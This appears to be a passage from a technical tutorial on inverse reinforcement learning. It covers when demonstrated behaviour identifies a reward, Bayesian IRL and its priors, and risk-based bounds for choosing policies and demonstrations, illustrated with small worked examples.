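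| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.22 | −0.12 |
| State 1, switch | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| State 2, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| State 2, switch | −0.69 | −1.59 |

Both rewards produce exactly the observed policy. Under A, the two states are equally valuable, and the demonstrator stays in state 1 because staying gives a higher immediate reward. Under B, it stays partly because state 1 is more valuable than the other state.

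Now suppose that switching from state 1 stops working, so that both actions leave the demonstrator in state 1. The future is then the same either way, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under A, staying gives 1.39 more reward than trying to switch, so the demonstrator still stays 80 percent of the time. Under B, the difference is only 0.49, so the demonstrator stays 62 percent of the time.

Other rewards give more extreme predictions than these two. If v is x in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the gap is 1.39 − 0.9x, which can be any number depending on x. So for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and predicts that probability after the change. A prior can favour some of these rewards over others, but no amount of data from the original environment will change their relative odds.

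### The Boltzmann-rational counterpart

A similar formula holds when the demonstrator applies its softmax to optimal Q-values. In each state, λ log π(a | s) equals Q*(s, a) minus some number that is the same for all actions. The most likely action is the best one, and its Q-value is the optimal value V(s). Subtracting the equation for the best action from the equation for action a gives

λ [log π(a | s) − max log π(b | s)] = Q*(s, a) − V(s)

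where the maximum is over all actions b. Since Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],

r(s, a) = λ [log π(a | s) − max log π(b | s)] + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Again, V can be any function of the state. With r defined this way, r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] equals V(s) for the most likely action and is less than V(s) for any less likely action, so V solves the ordinary Bellman equation.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same changes to the reward, mainly potential shaping, leave the policy unchanged under both models. The two models still generally have different identified sets, meaning the collections of rewards that fit a given policy. When the sets differ, shaping a reward from one set always gives another reward in that set, never one in the other.

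The distance between the lines is λ max log π(b | s), which can vary with the state. The sets coincide only if this quantity is itself a shaping term. This happens, for example, when the favourite action has the same probability in every state, as with the animal in the two patches, where both models gave the same behaviour. In the two-state example, the quantity is −0.22 in state 1 and −0.69 in state 2. It doesn't depend on the action. Staying and switching lead to different states, so a shaping term is independent of the action only if Φ is the same in both states, which would also make the term equal in both states. The two values differ, so no reward fits this policy under both models.

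An unknown β also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined under either model. Multiplying the reward and λ by the same positive number scales all the Q-values by that number, so their ratios to λ and the policy stay the same. The observer therefore cannot distinguish a demonstrator with strong preferences and erratic choices from one with weak preferences and careful choices. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks policies correctly in the original environment because, apart from shaping, the mistake only rescales the reward. The scale matters when the observer must compare the reward with something in known units, such as the penalty of 1 for crossing between the animal's patches.

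### Rewards that depend on the next state

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action, but it could also depend on the next state, as R(s, a, s′). Cao and colleagues point out that this adds nothing while the environment stays fixed, because the agent's choices depend only on the average of R over next states. Skalse and Abate argue for keeping the next state in the notation because it exposes a further ambiguity, which they call S′-redistribution. Any change to R that preserves its average over next states leaves the behaviour the same.

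For example, suppose the animal succeeds in crossing three times in four, and gets a bonus of 1 when it succeeds and a penalty of 3 when it fails. The average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the animal behaves as if there were no bonus or penalty. If the chance of success falls to 0.5, the average becomes −1 and the animal has a new reason not to try.

Reward B raises the same issue. The table gives −0.61 for choosing "switch" in state 1, and the prediction of 62 percent assumed that the demonstrator gets this reward even when the switch fails. But the original log contains no failed switches. The shaping term could instead depend on the state the demonstrator reaches, so that R(s, a, s′) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′). A failed switch would then have a reward of log 0.2 + 1 − 0.9 = −1.51, the gap would again be 1.39, and the prediction would return to 80 percent. The 1999 theorem on potential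 shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell concerns this form, in which shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. To use the theorem for transfer, an observer would have to know that the shaping term in the true reward depends on the state reached rather than the action attempted.

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be too ambiguous to use in another. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank policies the same way, to 1, the maximum. If the transition probabilities change even slightly, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect the next state.

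A tiny change can do this because the ambiguity has no size limit. Multiplying the animal's bonus and penalty by 1,000 leaves the average at zero. But if the chance of success then falls from 0.75 to 0.749, the average drops to −4, which outweighs a berry reward of 1. The theorem therefore describes the worst case over all rewards that fit, including ones that few observers would take seriously. An observer who wants a guarantee has to rule those out by making more assumptions or observing behaviour in more than one situation.

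### A known reward in every state

Economists usually remedy this by assuming that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the researcher specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. Following Magnac and Thesmar, Kang proves in three steps that if the anchor action a_s in each state s has zero reward, the policy determines the whole reward.

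1. The softmax gives the difference between any action's Q-value and the anchor's, since Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_s) = λ[log π(a | s) − log π(a_s | s)].
2. The softmax also gives Q(s, a_s) = V(s) + λ log π(a_s | s). Because the anchor's reward is zero, the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a_s) = γE[V(s′)], where the average is over next states after the anchor action. Together they give V(s) = −λ log π(a_s | s) + γE[V(s′)]. The unknown reward has dropped out. What remains is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, and it has exactly one solution.
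3. With V in hand, Q(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s) for every action, and r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

In the two-state example, suppose that staying has zero reward in both states. Step 2 gives V(1) = 0.22 + 0.9V(1), so V(1) is 2.23, and similarly V(2) is 6.93. Step 3 gives rewards for switching of −5.62 in state 1 and 4.23 in state 2. The same steps work for the Boltzmann-rational model if log π(a | s) − max_b log π(b | s) replaces log π(a | s), but the rewards for switching are very different, at −1.39 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

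This table shows how often each version predicts that the demonstrator will choose "stay" in state 1 after switching breaks.

| Anchor | Maximum causal entropy | Boltzmann-rational |
|---|---|---|
| Staying has zero reward | 99.6% | 80% |
| Switching has zero reward | 72% | 67% |

All four versions fit the original behaviour perfectly. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every policy fits some reward with the anchor at zero. That is fair while the environment stays the same, but for predictions about a new environment, the anchor has to be true. An economist who sets the reward of "doing nothing" to zero in every state for convenience is assuming something about people's preferences, and the prediction may depend heavily on that assumption.

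Setting one option's reward to zero leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined. If β is unknown, all the recovered rewards grow in proportion to the assumed λ, so the observer needs one more known reward, such as a price, to fix the scale.

### Demonstrators who plan differently

An observer who knows none of the rewards can look for another demonstrator that has the same reward but a different discount factor. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0, whose choices depend only on immediate rewards, enters the two-state world. Under A it stays 80 percent of the time in state 1 and 50 percent in state 2, while under B it stays 62 percent of the time in state 1 and 71 percent in state 2. Watching it therefore shows whether A or B is the right reward. According to Cao and colleagues, the difficulty arises because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with preferences over future states, and a single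 policy cannot separate them.

For a general condition, suppose that two rewards both fit both demonstrators. The difference between the rewards must then be a shaping term for each of them:

Φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)] for every state and action

The subscripts mark each demonstrator's discount factor and transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if this equation forces at least one of the two functions to be constant. In that case, the two rewards differ only by a constant, which no behaviour could reveal.

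This definition is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, the calculation places I − γ₁T_a for one demonstrator next to I − γ₂T_a for the other, where I is the identity matrix and T_a is that demonstrator's own matrix of transition probabilities. It then stacks the results for all the actions. With n states, the stacked matrix has 2n columns, and the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, is 2n − 1. For three demonstrators, the required rank is 3n − 1. The same test works for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, since the unknown values enter their formula in the same way.

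If the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, the condition holds when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value does not depend on the agent's action. To see why, let h = γ₁Φ₁ − γ₂Φ₂. The equation above becomes E[h(s′)] = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s). The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so h is a constant c, and so Φ₁ − Φ₂ = c. Combining the two gives (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ₁ = c(1 − γ₂), so Φ₁ is constant.

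The last step divides by γ₁ − γ₂, so with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities could grow about a hundredfold in the recovered values. Errors in the transition probabilities are also a problem, because a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. For this case, Rolland and colleagues require the matrix to be far enough from losing another rank, relative to the size of the errors.

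A change of environment can replace a change of discount factor. In the two-state world, watching the same demonstrator before and after the switch breaks would be enough. Rolland and colleagues tested a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent moves up, down, left or right but sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Two demonstrators with the same discount factor but slip rates of 20 and 40 percent were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Two discount factors with a single slip rate also worked. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the theorem requires.

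Perfectly optimal demonstrators can also reveal more when observed in several environments instead of one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can choose the environments. According to Cao and colleagues, behaviour in suitably chosen environments determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to an additive constant and a scale factor. The scale factor remains unknown because optimal demonstrators make no errors whose frequency could reveal it.

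All these results require the observer to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where they are unknown. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced both policies, so the data could not show which pair was right. About 40 percent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. In each test problem, only the true discount factors fitted the full set of demonstrators.

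### Rewards that no demonstrator can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves on its own, the reward stays ambiguous however many demonstrators the observer watches. Examples include the weather and, for a small investor, the stock market. If an agent enjoys sunshine but cannot change the weather, the enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect the agent's choices.

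This kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless, because a reward for sunshine will not affect choices in a new environment either, unless the agent gains some control over the weather.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to restrict the reward. Suppose the observer knows that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. The formula for r(s, a) must then give the same answer for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

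λ [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ (E[v(s′) | a] − E[v(s′) | b])

The left-hand side comes from the data, and the equation determines v up to a constant if constant functions are the only ones whose expected next value is the same under every action. As Rolland and colleagues note, the same condition applies to two demonstrators with different discount factors.

The animal in the two patches meets this condition. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, it crosses from the bare patch 68 percent of the time, so the log odds of crossing are 0.75. Trying to cross raises its chance of being among the berries at the next step by 0.75. The equation is therefore 0.75 = 0.8 × 0.75 × (v(berry) − v(bare)), and the difference in value is 1.25. The formula for the reward of staying then gives r(berry) − r(bare) = 0.75 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1, which is the true difference. An observer who knows β and knows that the reward depends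 only on the patch can therefore predict what the animal will do once crossing carries a known penalty.

The data can also contradict the restriction to rewards that depend only on the state. In the two-state world with "stay" and "switch", such a reward would give the same odds of choosing state 1 from either state. The demonstrator favours state 1 by four to one from state 1 but is indifferent from state 2, so no such reward fits.

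Call two states linked if the agent can choose between them from the same state. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues show that the policy determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. A chequerboard on which the agent must move one square up, down, left or right at each step fails this test, because the squares it can choose between are always the same colour. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from every white one doesn't affect behaviour, since the two changes cancel from one step to the next. Letting the agent stay put would link the colours, and the policy would then determine the reward up to a constant. Fu, Luo and Levine had proposed a similar condition in 2018 for methods that learn a reward by adversarial training, but Cao and colleagues found that it was insufficient on some readings.

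### Deadlines

If the task ends at a known time, one demonstrator can reveal as much about the reward as several would. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They assumed deterministic transitions and a reward that is fixed throughout the task, though it may depend on the action. Near the deadline the demonstrator has less future to plan for, so its behaviour changes under the same reward. At the last step it acts as if its discount factor were zero.

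In the two-state world with nothing to gain after the deadline, a demonstrator with reward A has an 80 percent chance of staying in state 1 at every step. With reward B, the chance starts close to 80 percent if the deadline is far off and drops to 62 percent at the last step. To see this difference, the observer needs many separate runs and a record of how much time was left at each choice.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to any known final reward. In the deterministic case, the result holds if the agent can reach every state and return to its starting point by loops whose lengths have no common factor, and if the horizon is long enough. These loop lengths rule out the alternating pattern of the chequerboard. In one of their examples, which has three states and loops of two and three steps, a horizon of seven steps is enough.

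### When transfer is safe

Recovering the reward up to a constant is enough to predict behaviour in any new environment, as long as the demonstrator's reward and choice model stay the same, but most predictions require less. Rolland and colleagues asked when every reward that fits two observed demonstrators leads to the right policy in a given third environment. They found that this happens exactly when observing a demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In matrix terms, adding that demonstrator to the stack must raise the rank by exactly n, the number of its own unknown values. If the condition fails, some reward fits all the observations but gives a suboptimal policy in the new environment.

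This is consistent with the negative theorem of Skalse and Abate, who assume a single observed policy and allow rewards that depend on the next state. Rolland and colleagues observe several demonstrators and assume that rewards depend only on the state and action.

Rolland and colleagues tried the condition on a grid with wind, where each step also pushes the agent one square in a random direction. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so no number of demonstrators can determine the reward. But after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, further ones added nothing, and a reward that fitted those four gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern new to all of them. They suspect that the number of demonstrators needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

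Their other test is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its actions. With 400 states, the two observed environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. The inferred reward could still be transferred safely to a third environment in which productivity was at least 15 times as volatile as in the other two. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the data determined the weights exactly, without even an unknown constant.

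Two demonstrators in one environment can also be enough to predict the behaviour of someone with any other discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an action that commutes with all the others, meaning that the order of the two actions doesn't affect where the agent is likely to end up. An action that never changes the state commutes with every other action, so being able to wait is enough if nothing changes while the agent waits.

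## The posterior over rewards and decisions based on it

When many rewards fit the same behaviour, an observer who has to act needs some way to weigh them against each other. Bayesian IRL uses the posterior for this. Ramachandran and Amir proposed the method in 2007, with two assumptions about the demonstrator. It tries to maximise its total reward, which excludes an agent that takes random actions in order to explore, and its policy stays the same over time. Given the reward, its choices are then independent. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and n observed pairs of state and action, the posterior is

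P(R | log) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(sᵢ, a′; R))]

where the product is over the n pairs and the sum is over the actions available in state sᵢ. The environment's transition probabilities also affect how likely a log is, but they are the same for every reward and cancel. The pairs do not have to form a continuous path, and they can come from several demonstrators with the same reward.

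### The missing normaliser

This is the formula in later work such as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran and Amir printed a different one. They wrote the likelihood of the whole log as

(1/Z) × exp(β × Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R))

and absorbed Z into the posterior's normalising constant. They noted that this constant is hard to compute, but that their sampling method only needs the ratio between the probabilities of two rewards. The trouble is that Z is the product of the softmax denominators, which depend on the reward, so it does not cancel from the ratio.

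Adding a constant c to the reward of every state raises every Q* value by c/(1 − γ). This multiplies the printed likelihood by exp(βnc/(1 − γ)), although the demonstrator's preferences haven't changed. In the full softmax, the shift multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the likelihood stays the same.

The effect is large even in the two-patch example. For the animal that crossed from the bare patch nine times in ten, with β = 3 and γ = 0.8, the observed Q-values add up to 36.75 under the true reward (1 for berries, 0 for the bare patch) and 50 under a reward of 1 in both patches. The printed formula therefore favours the constant reward by a factor of exp(39.75), or about 10¹⁷, whereas the full softmax favours the true reward by 40 to 1.

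Raising the reward of any state never lowers the printed likelihood. If rewards must lie between −R_max and R_max, the likelihood is highest when every state has reward R_max, whatever the demonstrator did.

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) wrote out the posterior implied by the 2007 formula. They called its exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach, and used the full softmax instead. They also put a prior on β, so the observer can infer β along with the reward.

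### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggested several priors for different kinds of problem. All but the last treat the rewards of different states as independent.

| Prior | Density | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant for r between −R_max and R_max | No prior knowledge |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have negligible reward |
| Laplace | ∝ exp(−\|r\|/2σ) | The same, with more room for large exceptions |
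| Beta | ∝ 1/√(r(R_max − r)) for r between 0 and R_max | Planning tasks with a few valuable goals |
| Ising | ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)) | Neighbouring states have related rewards |

The Beta prior doesn't quite suit its purpose. It is symmetric, so it expects as many states with high rewards as with low ones.

In the Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, the first sum is over pairs of neighbouring states. With the signs as printed, J must be negative for the prior to favour similar rewards in neighbouring states. Ramachandran and Amir used this prior for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Each state records the agent's position and facts such as whether a door is locked. Many states that differ in one such fact are equally good. For example, once the agent has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked.

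They also suggested a constant density over all real numbers for an observer who does not want to choose R_max. This prior works badly with the full softmax. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the product of prior and likelihood has an infinite integral and cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution.

### The link to Ng and Russell's program

A Laplace prior can serve the same purpose as the penalty in Ng and Russell's linear program, because its logarithm is a constant minus a multiple of Σ |r(s)|, which is the penalty they subtract. Ramachandran and Amir state a stronger theorem without proof. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, the program is equivalent to finding the most probable reward under their posterior with a Laplace prior.

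The two-patch example contradicts this if we use the posterior as printed. For a policy that crosses from the bare patch and stays among the berries, the Q-values sum to 1.25 r(bare) + 8.75 r(berry). Both coefficients are positive, so the most probable reward for the bare patch is never negative, however weak the prior. Ng and Russell's program gives it −1 unless the penalty is heavy. The full softmax comes closer because it depends on the gap between the chosen action and the others. But its logarithm levels off as the gap grows, while the program's objective keeps rising in proportion to it. The theorem is better read as an analogy in which the penalty acts as a prior and the preference for wide gaps acts as a likelihood.

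### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. They simulated two demonstrators, neither of which followed a softmax choice model. One learned by trial and error but stopped before its policy became optimal, and the other maximised its reward over a fixed number of steps slightly shorter than the true horizon. For both demonstrators, the Bayesian method with a uniform prior gave estimates closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, and policies based on those estimates lost less value. In the adventure games, the Ising prior gave better reward estimates than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

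The policy losses are stronger evidence than the distance from the true reward, because that distance partly reflects the scale and average level of the estimate, which behaviour may not determine.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis obtained much less favourable results for the 2007 method. They averaged over 100 random environments, with demonstrators that followed a softmax over optimal Q-values. Their own method, with the full softmax, found policies that beat the demonstrator's even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The 2007 method and Ng and Russell's program did not improve on the demonstrator on average and were often much worse. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed the 2007 method's results to its restrictive prior, but the missing normaliser may also have contributed, since their version left it out too. The test also favoured their method, because its choice model matched the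 demonstrators exactly.

### Acting on the average reward

An observer who wants a single estimate can report the posterior mean, which minimises expected squared error, or the median, which minimises expected absolute error. Another common choice is the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, but Ramachandran and Amir warn that it can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

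For apprenticeship learning, the mean has a stronger justification. Suppose the observer must pick one policy now and wants the highest expected value, given its uncertainty about the reward. For a fixed policy π, the value from a starting state s is

V(s) = Σ w(s, s′) R(s′)

where w(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′. These weights depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. Taking the average over the posterior therefore gives

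E[V(s)] = Σ w(s, s′) E[R(s′)]

The right-hand side is the value of π when the reward is the posterior mean. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every starting state. It also minimises the expected loss relative to the true optimum, because the expected value of the optimum does not depend on which policy the observer picks.

After the animal crosses nine times in ten, the three candidate berry rewards of 0, 0.18 and 1 have probabilities of 2, 9 and 89 percent, so the mean reward is about 0.91. If each attempt to cross now reduces the reward by 1, crossing from the bare patch is worthwhile whenever berries are worth more than 1/3, so someone acting for the animal should cross. After six crossings in ten, the mean is only 0.12, and it is better to stay.

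The proof assumes that value is linear in the reward, so it does not cover an observer who cares more about bad outcomes than good ones. It also assumes that the transition probabilities are known, though they can be those of a new environment. If they are uncertain and correlated with the reward, the average of w × R no longer equals the product of the averages. Finally, the proof assumes that the apprentice learns nothing more about the reward while acting.

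Ramachandran and Amir make the stronger claim that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the expected p-norm of the losses across starting states, for every p. Their argument works for p = 1, the plain sum, but fails for larger p. Suppose there are two starting states and two equally likely rewards, and this policy loses 1 from the first start under one reward and 1 from the second start under the other. The expected total loss and the expected largest loss (p = ∞) are both 1. If a different action at the second start would lose 1.1 under the first reward and nothing under the second, switching to it raises the expected total loss to 1.05 but lowers the expected largest loss to 0.55, because both losses now occur under the same reward.

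### What data cannot change

Reward functions that give the same choice probabilities have the same relative odds in the posterior as in the prior, however much data is observed.

In the earlier two-state world, the demonstrator stays 80 percent of the time in state 1 and 50 percent in state 2, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the observer assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and gives each of the four rewards an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After unlimited data, the observer knows the policy exactly but still has a distribution over the two state values, V(1) and V(2). As before, the prediction for a broken switch in state 1 depends on the reward gap between staying and trying to switch, which is 1.39 − 0.9 × (V(1) − V(2)).

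Restricting the prior to rewards that fit the policy gives this gap a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.67. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the predicted probability of staying runs from 52 to 80 percent. Tripling the prior's standard deviation widens the range to between 22 and 94 percent. Choosing a wide prior to limit its influence on the result therefore makes the prediction less precise.

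The formula for the rewards is linear in the state values, so the average of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour also does. This average is therefore safe to use in the original environment.

### Planning with a centroid

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask which of the remaining rewards an observer with no prior knowledge should use. They argue that the uniform prior is not neutral, because it makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour.

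In the earlier fork, for example, if all four actions have independent rewards, uniform between −1 and 1, an optimal agent prefers R, which leads to a further choice, with a probability of 64 percent. An observer who really believes that the rewards are independent should accept this result, because an action that leads to more options is more likely to be the best. Lazzati and Metelli, however, regard it as a bias.

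Their alternative is a uniform distribution over rewards whose value functions and advantages stay within fixed limits, where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state. They prove that, in the original environment, this gives every policy the same weight (for softmax models, every policy whose smallest probability exceeds some minimum). They then take the centroid, or average, of the rewards in this set that fit the demonstrator. Up to a positive scale and an added constant, it has a simple form:

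| Choice model | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for any other |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s) − max log π(b \| s) |

The softmax formulas follow from the identified sets. Every reward that fits the observed behaviour is one of these expressions times 1/β, plus V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero and the terms containing it drop out of the average.

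If the choice model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward. In a new environment, it mostly gives a policy that repeats the demonstrated actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid on a 10-by-10 grid, reversing the effect of the movement actions after the demonstration. The resulting policies repeated the demonstrator's actions as far as possible.

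That is a sensible guess if the demonstrator likes the actions themselves, but a poor one if it only wants to reach a place. Someone who pressed "right" to get to a door on the right would want to press "left" once the controls are reversed. In the two-state world, the centroid predicts that the demonstrator will still stay 80 percent of the time after the switch breaks, while the average gap under the Gaussian prior corresponds to 67 percent. Lazzati and Metelli present their distribution as a compromise between picking an arbitrary reward and preparing for the worst one, and do not claim that it describes real demonstrators.

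### Bounding how bad a policy could be

A policy's average loss over the posterior can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large loss. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the whole posterior to bound a policy's loss in terms of value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance. The loss has a 95 percent probability of being at or below the 0.95-VaR.

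For the animal that crossed nine times in ten, the policy of crossing despite the penalty loses nothing if the taste for berries is strong, loses 0.58 if it is weak, and loses 1.25 if there is none. These three cases have probabilities of 89, 9 and 2 percent, so the 0.95-VaR is 0.58 and the 0.99-VaR is 1.25.

In larger problems, Brown and Niekum estimate the bound from samples:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior.
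2. For each one, compute how much value the policy loses relative to the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and take one slightly above the desired quantile, to allow for sampling error.

With 1,000 samples, for example, a 95 percent confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. This correction assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling methods produce correlated ones. Brown and Niekum also require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1, because rescaling the reward could otherwise make the loss arbitrarily large.

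They tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain and optimal demonstrations of 100 steps. They compared it with Syed and Schapire's older bound, which uses a general inequality for averages and needs no prior over rewards.

| Upper bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

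In these grids, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative at these sample sizes. It would reach 0.94 only with 23,146 demonstrations. The VaR bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98 percent of cases.

The older bound, however, holds for any true reward in its class, while the Bayesian one relies on the prior and the choice model. Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random from the space over which their observer had a uniform prior, which is the most favourable case for the Bayesian bound. When 20 percent of the demonstrator's steps were random and the observer set β to 50, the bound was often too low.

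The observer can also use the bound to rank policies. In a driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the observer one demonstration of safe driving and three policies to evaluate.

| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

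The feature-count bound assumes the worst possible reward given how often the policy and the demonstration differ on each feature. It ranks the safe driver worst because the demonstrator changed lanes at random, while the safe driver prefers one lane. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because it gives little weight to rewards that would make the demonstrated actions unlikely.

### Risk-averse policies

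Brown and Niekum then search for a policy with a low VaR. They start from the optimal policy for the most likely reward, change the action in whichever single state reduces the 0.99-VaR most, and repeat until no change helps. In a small grid, the one demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The search replaced the starting policy, which was based on red being only slightly worse, with one that avoided red squares in case they were much worse.

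This search can't replace the posterior with its mean, because a quantile is not linear in the reward. It can also lead to strange choices. For the animal that crossed only six times in ten, the strong taste for berries has a probability of just over 2 percent. Staying loses 2.5 if the taste is strong and nothing otherwise, so its 0.99-VaR is 2.5. Crossing has a 0.99-VaR of only 1.25. An observer who minimises the 0.99-VaR will therefore cross, although staying is better under the other two rewards, which together have a probability of almost 98 percent. Bajgar and colleagues mention a related criterion, conditional value at risk, which averages the outcomes in the worst tail instead of using only the threshold where the tail begins.

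### Knowing when to stop

An apprentice can use the same bound to decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated robot stop asking for demonstrations once its VaR bound falls below a threshold. They divide the loss by the difference in value between the optimal policy and a random one, so a threshold of 0.3 means losing at most 30 percent of that difference.

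They compared this with two simpler rules. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts a set of held-out demonstrations. On grids and a driving task, the VaR rule almost always stopped when the true loss was below the threshold, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer still but was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

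Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, who gave demonstrations until the robot stopped and then rated its policy from 1 to 5.

| | VaR rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

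The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. About 14 percent of participants' demonstrations in the grid task and 8 percent in the driving task were suboptimal. In simulations with deliberately noisy demonstrations, the robot stopped too early in fewer than 5 percent of cases as long as fewer than about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

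A robot that passes this test has seen enough data for the environment in which it was tested, but not necessarily for other environments. In the two-state world, enough data would reduce the bound to zero, but the response to a broken switch would still be unknown.

### Choosing what to ask

An observer who can ask for particular demonstrations may need fewer of them. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), the observer asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where the current policy has the highest VaR. In an earlier method by Lopes and colleagues, the observer asks about the state where it is least sure which action the demonstrator would take. In one small grid, the observer using the earlier method asked its second question about another state next to a blue square that the agent could not avoid from there. The observer using the risk-aware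 method asked about a yellow square, where the answer could improve the policy.

On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, the risk-aware questions reduced the policy's loss faster than the earlier method's questions did. In a separate test, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-aware ones to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Trinh and colleagues found a smaller gain, with similar questions reducing the number of states that the demonstrator had to label by 13 percent.

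The robot can also show a path of its own and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts. For this kind of question, Brown and colleagues compared their method with one that chooses the path expected to reveal the most about the reward. That method learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, while theirs took 0.01 seconds.

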